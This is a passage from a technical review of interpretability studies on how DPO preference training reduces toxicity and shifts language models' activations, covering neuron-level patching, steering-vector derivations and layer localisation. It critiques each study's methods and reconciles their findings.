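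However, it doesn't explain their location. In the wrapper experiments, Jain and colleagues found the clearest cases of a few removable neurons at the lower of their two learning rates, also 10⁻⁶. This fits poorly with the idea that training without a KL term produced drastic changes, although the same learning rate can have different effects in such different models.

Other experiments also give the conjecture little support. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a KL penalty hardly affects how many weights change. Yang and colleagues added an explicit penalty to DPO and found value vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99, much as in the original runs without one. They themselves attribute the small changes to KL regularisation, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher, so comparing the two sets of runs doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

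The REPO experiments are the most direct evidence against the conjecture. REPO includes an explicit KL penalty on non-toxic text, yet it changed the weights more than DPO did, and its effects on the activations were concentrated in the later layers and on the toxic tokens. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues had the classifier judge averaged stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes spread out over many tokens. So the rest of the objective affected where the changes fell, even with the KL penalty still in place. However, they illustrate this with the activations on a single prompt, and a change concentrated in the activations need not be concentrated in the weights. None of these studies reports a proper test, which would require training one model on the same pairs with and without the penalty, at several learning rates, and comparing where the weights change.

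### How far the result extends

GPT-2 medium is a small model from 2019 that had received no instruction training, and the partial restoration in Llama 2 suggests that the account doesn't apply unchanged to other models. Toxicity may also be unusually easy to bypass. Much of what the toxic vectors promote is a limited set of words, which the model can often avoid by choosing a different next token. After "Holy", for instance, the DPO model's first choice was "cow". A harmful ability that takes many steps of reasoning might not depend on a few value vectors.

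The pairs were also artificial, because they contrasted GPT-2's usual text with text steered towards toxicity, while people's preferences between two answers usually involve several qualities at once. The same probe selected the toxic neurons and steered the rejected answers, so any flaw in it would affect both the training and the analysis. Only the final toxicity scores came from an independent tool.

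A single linear direction may also be too simple to describe toxicity. Yang and colleagues took the three main directions of the 128 toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium, which correspond roughly to offensive swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the model's value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. After DPO, a similar share of neurons contributed less toxicity along one direction and more along another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic, and whether DPO reduced its toxicity, can therefore depend on which kind of toxicity the probe captures.

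## DPO in larger models: distributed shifts or one steering direction

Lee and colleagues traced DPO's effect on GPT-2 to a few toxic neurons that become less active. Three later studies of mostly larger models describe the change differently. Yang and colleagues find small shifts across all MLP neurons. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO adds nearly the same vector to every hidden state. *Alignment is Localized* places the preference signal in the middle layers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

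### Retesting the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues used DPO on four pretrained models (GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with the preference pairs from Lee and colleagues' original GPT-2 study. They identified toxic neurons in the same way, with a separate probe for each model, but kept the top 256 instead of 128. They scored toxicity with a different detector, Detoxify, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the original study.

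They then tested the toxic neurons with activation patching. They set each neuron in the pretrained model to its average activation in the DPO model, measured on the prompts that Lee and colleagues had used. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, the patch should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. When they counted only neurons that promote at least one recognisably toxic word, the share was between 0.4% and 20%.

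In two of the models, the toxic neurons still contribute disproportionately to the effect. In GPT-2, they make up about 0.26% of MLP neurons but account for a quarter of the effect. In Gemma and Llama, the patch lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.01, which could be noise.

### The four neuron groups

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to toxicity. If **w** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the contribution is

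$$c_i = m_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

where m_i is the neuron's activation and **v**_i its value vector. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity than before, depending on the model, and the others contributed more. The net reduction is therefore what remains after a great deal of cancellation.

They sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. This table uses invented numbers to show how each kind of neuron can lower toxicity by the same amount.

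| Group | **v**·**w** | Activation before → after | Contribution before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 1 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Toxic, negative | 1 | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.10 → −0.14 |
| Anti-toxic, positive | −1 | 0.10 → 0.14 | −0.10 → −0.14 |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −1 | −0.10 → −0.06 | 0.10 → 0.06 |

The original account covered only the first group. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons, whereas in GPT-2, where most activations are negative, the two negative groups contain 90% of them.

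Much of the apparent division of labour between the groups follows from how Yang and colleagues defined them. Every neuron has one of the four combinations of signs, so the groups together contain all the neurons whose contribution fell. The value vectors hardly changed, so a contribution could fall only if a toxic neuron's activation went down or an anti-toxic neuron's went up. Across all neurons, including those whose contribution rose, the correlation between the change in activation and the value vector's similarity to the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004. Yang and colleagues describe the activation shifts as largely random.

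### What patching all four groups proves

Giving all four groups their average activations from the DPO model lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did.

| Model | Pretrained | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO | Four groups' share of DPO's effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 121 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 117 |
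| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 85 |

The patch beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and did slightly worse than DPO in Gemma and Llama. An appendix gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would make the patch's advantage larger.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved away from toxicity. Suppose 1,000 neurons each change toxicity by +1 or −1 at random. The total change will be close to zero, but keeping only the neurons that lowered toxicity gives about −500. Large enough random changes could therefore pass the same test. Yang and colleagues suggest that the patch beat DPO because it left out the neurons that moved towards toxicity. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2.

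The paper does not report two comparisons that would help. Patching every MLP neuron at once would show how much of DPO's effect passes through these average activations, and applying the same selection to random shifts would show how much of the result comes from the selection.

Each group's contribution is also hard to determine because Yang and colleagues patched the groups cumulatively, and a different order might have given different results. In Llama, the last group they added produced just over half of the total reduction, although it has only a quarter of the neurons.

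The description of the patch may also be incomplete. Fixing more than half of a model's MLP neurons at constant values should badly damage its predictions, yet the log perplexity of GPT-2 and Llama stayed the same to two decimal places. The patch may instead have added each neuron's average shift to its normal activation, which would do less damage, but this is a guess.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues selected neurons without considering how DPO had changed them. They shifted the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, always in the direction that lowers toxicity according to the probe. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and lowered toxicity more than DPO in the other three models, though the overlap between Llama's outputs and real text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Tiny coordinated changes can thus make a model much less toxic, but the near-zero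 correlation above suggests that DPO's own changes are far less coordinated.

### What survives of the bypass account

The toxic value vectors remain after DPO in all four models, and many small changes still seem to add up to a large one. However, reduced activity in a small set of toxic neurons is not the main reason toxicity falls. If DPO bypasses toxicity in larger models, it does so by shifting the output of the whole network.

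*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested whether a model's activations still distinguish toxic from non-toxic text after DPO, which the survival of the value vectors doesn't show by itself. During training, probes on the model's own activations determined which answers counted as toxic. The rate of toxic outputs fell from 23% to 14–15%. New probes trained afterwards still ranked a toxic text above a non-toxic one 93% of the time when DPO had used one probe, and 99% when it had used ten.

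However, the paper contrasts these results with DPO based on a separate text classifier, which does not similarly reward the model for keeping toxicity detectable in its activations. Preferences in most DPO training are also based only on the text of the answers, so the high figures may not apply there.

### Deriving a steering vector from the DPO loss

Raina and colleagues start from the last step of the model's computation. The final hidden state **h** is a vector computed from the prompt, and every token y has an output embedding **e**_y. The model's log-probability for the next token is

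$$\log \pi(y|x) = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_y - \log\sum_{y'}\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_{y'})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every candidate token and cancels when we compare two of them. For a preferred token y_w and a rejected token y_l, this leaves

$$\log \pi(y_w|x)-\log \pi(y_l|x)=\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{y_w}-\mathbf{e}_{y_l})$$

Suppose **h** is (2, 1), the preferred token's embedding is (1, 0) and the rejected token's is (0, 1). The logit gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the preferred token is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The difference between the embeddings is (1, −1). Adding half of it to **h** gives (2.5, 0.5), which raises the gap to 2 and makes the preferred token about 7.4 times as probable.

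The reference model adds only a constant to this gap in the DPO loss, so it affects the size of the gradient with respect to **h** but not its direction. For this pair of tokens, **h** should move along **e**_{y_w} − **e**_{y_l} to lower the loss, whatever the prompt. Raina and colleagues call this difference the preference vector and conclude that DPO learns to steer the model along it.

An earlier paper, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), makes a similar argument. It proves that one gradient step on a simplified preference loss is equivalent to adding a steering vector averaged over the dataset. The proof assumes that training changes the hidden states directly, but real training changes the weights, which can move the hidden states differently for different prompts.

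### Adding and subtracting the vector

The experiments mostly used Llama-2-7B, trained with DPO on two public datasets of human preferences. For each held-out prompt, Raina and colleagues calculated the shift in the final hidden state by subtracting its value before DPO from its value after. They averaged these shifts to get an empirical steering vector. The shifts were nearly parallel to the average, with most cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.96. The second singular value of the matrix of all shifts was typically less than a tenth of the first.

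These figures show one dominant direction but don't rule out others. At a cosine similarity of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies outside the average direction. If no other direction has more than a hundredth of the main one's energy, that 12% must be spread over at least a dozen directions.

Adding a preference vector to the pretrained model's hidden states made its answers better aligned and less toxic up to a point, after which they drifted from the request. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's hidden states nearly restored its pre-DPO behaviour.

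The two experiments used different vectors, although the paper often treats them as the same. For addition, it defines the vector as the difference between two output embeddings. For subtraction, it uses the average shift in the hidden states. The derivation does not guarantee that these vectors are parallel, and Raina and colleagues do not report their cosine similarity.

The subtraction result also follows almost directly from the first measurement. If every shift is close to the average, subtracting the average from the final hidden state roughly restores the original state, which determines the next token. The experiment confirms that the shifts are similar across prompts but adds little evidence about how DPO produced them.

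The addition experiment shows that a vector can reproduce some of DPO's effect. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) also steers models towards preferred behaviour without changing the weights, using vectors extracted from as few as a hundred preference pairs. The vector is an effective substitute in both cases, but this doesn't prove that DPO itself works by adding one.

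### The step from one pair to one direction

The derivation gives a fixed direction for one pair of tokens, but a preference dataset contains many pairs. If "Yes" is preferred to "No" in one example and "No" to "Yes" in another, the two preference vectors are opposites and average to zero. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) notes that the identity alone doesn't imply a common direction across examples when the token pair varies. For full answers, the identity is also exact only at the position where the two answers first diverge. After that, the preceding text differs, so the hidden states differ and the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel.

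Moving along the preference vector doesn't always make the preferred token more probable, even for a single pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Subtracting the embedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes much of what the two negative words have in common, so the remaining vector can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. In their analysis of longer answers, the effect also depends on the hidden states throughout both answers.

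The vector that widens the gap between two answers does not necessarily improve behaviour. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Some probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

The form of the gradient is not specific to DPO either. For a single example token y, the direction in which SFT pushes the hidden state is

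$$\mathbf{e}_y-\sum_{y'}\pi(y'|x)\,\mathbf{e}_{y'}$$

This is the example token's embedding minus the average embedding under the model's current probabilities. It is also a difference between output embeddings, although the average depends on the prompt. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes DPO's gradient as the difference between two such terms, so the average embedding cancels when each answer is a single token. If this algebra were enough to conclude that DPO only steers the model, we could conclude nearly the same about SFT.

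SFT can also concentrate activation changes in one direction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that, across three tasks, one component explained 68% to 79% of the variance in these changes at layer 7 but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Raina and colleagues instead found the strongest concentration in the upper layers after DPO. It is unclear whether the method or the data caused the difference, because they report no SFT model trained on the same data.

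### Evidence that the shift depends on the prompt

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, seem to contradict the idea of a single DPO direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreak prompts, once with SFT and once with DPO. For each layer, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the activations after training from those before:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{after}}\approx W\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{before}}+\mathbf{b}$$

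Pan and colleagues then measured the effective rank of W − I, where I is the identity matrix. At the final layer, it fell to 1 for SFT but kept rising for DPO. They suggest that the preference pairs led to more varied outputs.

However, a vector shared by every prompt would appear in **b**, not in W − I. If DPO only added that vector, W would equal I and this analysis would find no directions. Raina and colleagues didn't subtract the average shift before their singular value decomposition, so a shared vector would dominate their result. DPO could therefore add a large common shift and smaller changes that vary by prompt in many directions, which would fit both sets of measurements.

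Smaller directions can have different, specific functions, which a single average would hide. Pan and colleagues link one minor direction in layer 14 to recognising a particular kind of automated jailbreak, and others to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories.

A fixed direction may also describe some effects of preference training better than others. Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank adapters with DPO on many concepts at once, and compared the resulting activation changes with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts. The two matched more closely for broad changes, such as the language or format of an answer, than for changes in how the answer develops an argument. They caution that a poor match with one steering vector doesn't rule out a better match with another fixed direction.

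### Low rank and belief

Raina and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe. They measured the quality, toxicity and truthfulness of the model's answers, but none of these measures can distinguish a model whose beliefs have changed from one that only answers differently. Making that distinction would require defining belief and testing for it, for example by checking whether the model draws consistent conclusions from a claim in new contexts.

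The rank of an activation change cannot replace such a test. Suppose a model represents its judgment of a source's reliability along one direction. Shifting its activations along that direction could change many of its later inferences. Most definitions would count this as a change of belief, yet the activation change would have rank one. Conversely, training a model to answer in French could require changes along many directions without altering its view of any fact.

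Reversibility also doesn't show that a change is shallow. If fine-tuning left the output embeddings unchanged, copying the original model's final hidden states into the fine-tuned model would largely restore the old next-token predictions, even if the earlier layers had changed a lot. A low-rank shift in activations doesn't imply a low-rank weight update either, because a full-rank update can shift activations in a single direction on the particular inputs a model receives.

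The size of the shift is also weak evidence about whether DPO changes a model's beliefs. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared hidden states on 400 benign and jailbreak instructions and found that DPO moved them less than SFT on refusals did. But DPO also improved safety only modestly, so the smaller shift may just reflect weaker training.

### A preference signal in the middle layers

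*Alignment is Localized* looks for the layers that carry the preference signal. It compares the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's Instruct version on 80 pairs of answers from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, it copies the Instruct model's activations at one layer into the pretrained model and measures the change in the log-probability gap between the better and worse answers. This change was largest in the middle layers.

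The comparison doesn't isolate DPO. A figure labels the tuned model "DPO", but the text describes its training as supervised fine-tuning. Differences between the two models could come from any part of the training that separates them.

The largest patching effect also does not show where training changed the model. Activations at layer 8 include the effects of all earlier layers, so copying them transfers changes that may have started in any of those layers. If the patch covers every token position, copying the final layer should give the pretrained model almost the same predictions as the Instruct model. A middle-layer patch with a larger effect would then widen the preference gap beyond the Instruct model's own. That excess would more likely come from combining two different models than from finding where the signal is stored.

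The reverse patch, which put the pretrained model's activations into the Instruct model, had little effect. This also fits poorly with a bottleneck in the middle layers. If the Instruct model depended on a preference signal found only in those layers, replacing their activations should have weakened its preferences. The paper interprets the asymmetry as evidence that the signal flows in one direction, but it may mean that later layers can recover the preference without the middle-layer signal.

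The regression that singled out layer 8 adds little support. Its coefficient for that layer is −0.18, so a larger activation difference there predicts a smaller gain in preference. The layer may still matter, but one would expect a positive coefficient if larger changes there produced stronger preferences.

The paper's low-rank result concerns the Instruct model's activations, not the difference between the two models. Patching in only the four strongest components of those activations had slightly more effect than patching in the complete activations (161.6 against 160.3). These components may mostly represent features that both models share, so the result doesn't show that preference training changed only four directions. It is also unclear how much of the variance they account for, since the text gives about 15% and a table column labelled "variance ratio" gives 0.986.

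### How the three accounts fit together

| | Yang and colleagues | Raina and colleagues | *Alignment is Localized* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | before and after DPO | before and after DPO | pretrained and Instruct |
| Behaviour studied | toxicity | general preferences | helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Measurement | each neuron's contribution along a toxicity probe | shift in the hidden state | preference gap after copying a layer |
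| Location | all MLP layers | mainly the final layer | one layer at a time |
| Main finding | small shifts in opposing directions | one dominant direction | largest effect in the middle |

Distributed neuron shifts are compatible with a single steering direction, because small changes in thousands of neurons can add up to one consistent shift even if many partly cancel. Yang and colleagues describe the individual changes, and Raina and colleagues describe their sum at the end of the network. The toxicity probe measures movement along one direction chosen in advance, so it can't show whether the sum has only one direction.

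The accounts differ more on location. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity generally grew towards the later layers, but note that this may be partly because they trained their probes on the final layer. Raina and colleagues found the strongest concentration in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. The middle-layer result comes from a smaller model with different training and a different intervention, so it doesn't refute either finding. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply all three measurements to the same model before and after DPO, and to an SFT model trained on the preferred answers alone.
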